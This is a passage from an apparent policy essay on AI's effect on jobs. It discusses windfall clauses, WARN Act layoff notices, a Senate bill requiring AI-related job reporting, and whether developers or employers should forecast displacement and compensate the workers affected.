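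Some people would rather tax the profits, so that elected governments can decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority. The clause could also help people in other countries. If an American model replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, the US government would collect the tax and probably spend most of it at home.

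A more serious weakness is that workers could lose their jobs without any developer earning a windfall. If several companies sold equally good models, competition would push down prices, and most of the gains would go to the businesses that used the models and to those businesses' customers. A developer that made $50 billion a year while its models replaced millions of people would owe nothing under this schedule. Anthropic, which is losing money, would also owe nothing today.

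OpenAI once had a related arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and sent anything above that to its non-profit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had reached it. A windfall clause would need to be a contract with someone who could refuse to release the company from it.

### Notice of layoffs

Employers must already by law warn workers about some job losses. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally requires companies with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or dismissing a large part of its workforce, if at least 50 people will lose their jobs. They must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

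The federal law does not require employers to say whether AI was the reason. New York's version requires longer notice and has lower thresholds, and in 2025 the state added a question about automation and AI to the form. Employers have reasons to hide AI's role or exaggerate it, since blaming AI may anger staff and customers but can also make ordinary cost-cutting look like innovation. American employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 layoffs in 2025, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in the Miami Herald. That was under 5% of the 1.2 million job cuts the firm recorded that year, and nobody had verified the employers' explanations.

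The larger problem is that layoff notices don't capture the harm Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because employers were mainly cutting back on hiring. A bank that cuts its graduate hiring from 200 a year to 100 has laid off nobody, so it has nobody to notify, and the other 100 graduates never find out that they would have had a job.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would come closer to measuring this. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many workers they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The Labor Department would publish the results. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

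The bill still depends on employers to identify the cause. Economists with hundreds of millions of records disagree about whether AI or remote work is to blame, so a personnel manager is unlikely to know. It would be better to require companies to report plain facts, such as how many people under 26 they hired in each occupation and how much they spent on AI. Researchers could then compare companies and estimate AI's effect.

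### Should the duty fall on the developer or the employer?

An employer decides which jobs to cut and knows who holds them. It should give those workers notice, and it should usually pay for any severance or retraining, because it chose to replace them and benefits from doing so. The developer may not know the cuts have happened.

But an employer's notice comes too late for many decisions. Sixty days is enough time to start looking for another job, but not to choose another profession. A student who began a four-year accounting degree in September 2026 will graduate in 2030, just as Amodei's forecast period ends. No employer owes her anything yet, and none is likely to know what AI will be able to do by then. If a developer has evidence of what it will be able to do, only the developer can warn her in time. Developers therefore have the duty to forecast, and their forecasts should cover particular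 kinds of work. A forecast of "a 40% chance that AI can do most first-year audit work by the end of 2028" would help her more than a warning about half of all entry-level jobs.

It is harder to say who should compensate displaced workers. Developers bear some responsibility because they help create the risk, but inventors in a competitive economy do not normally have to compensate everyone whose skills they make obsolete. Developers also receive only part of the gain. Suppose a law firm replaces ten junior employees, who cost it $1 million a year, with AI that costs $100,000. A 3% token tax would raise $3,000, while the firm and its clients would save $900,000. To support the ten people properly, a government would have to tax the wider gains, not just the developer's revenue.

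A levy on only the companies that issue warnings would be worse still, because a developer could avoid it by keeping quiet. Any levy should depend on what a company sells, whether or not its chief executive has predicted that its products will eliminate jobs.
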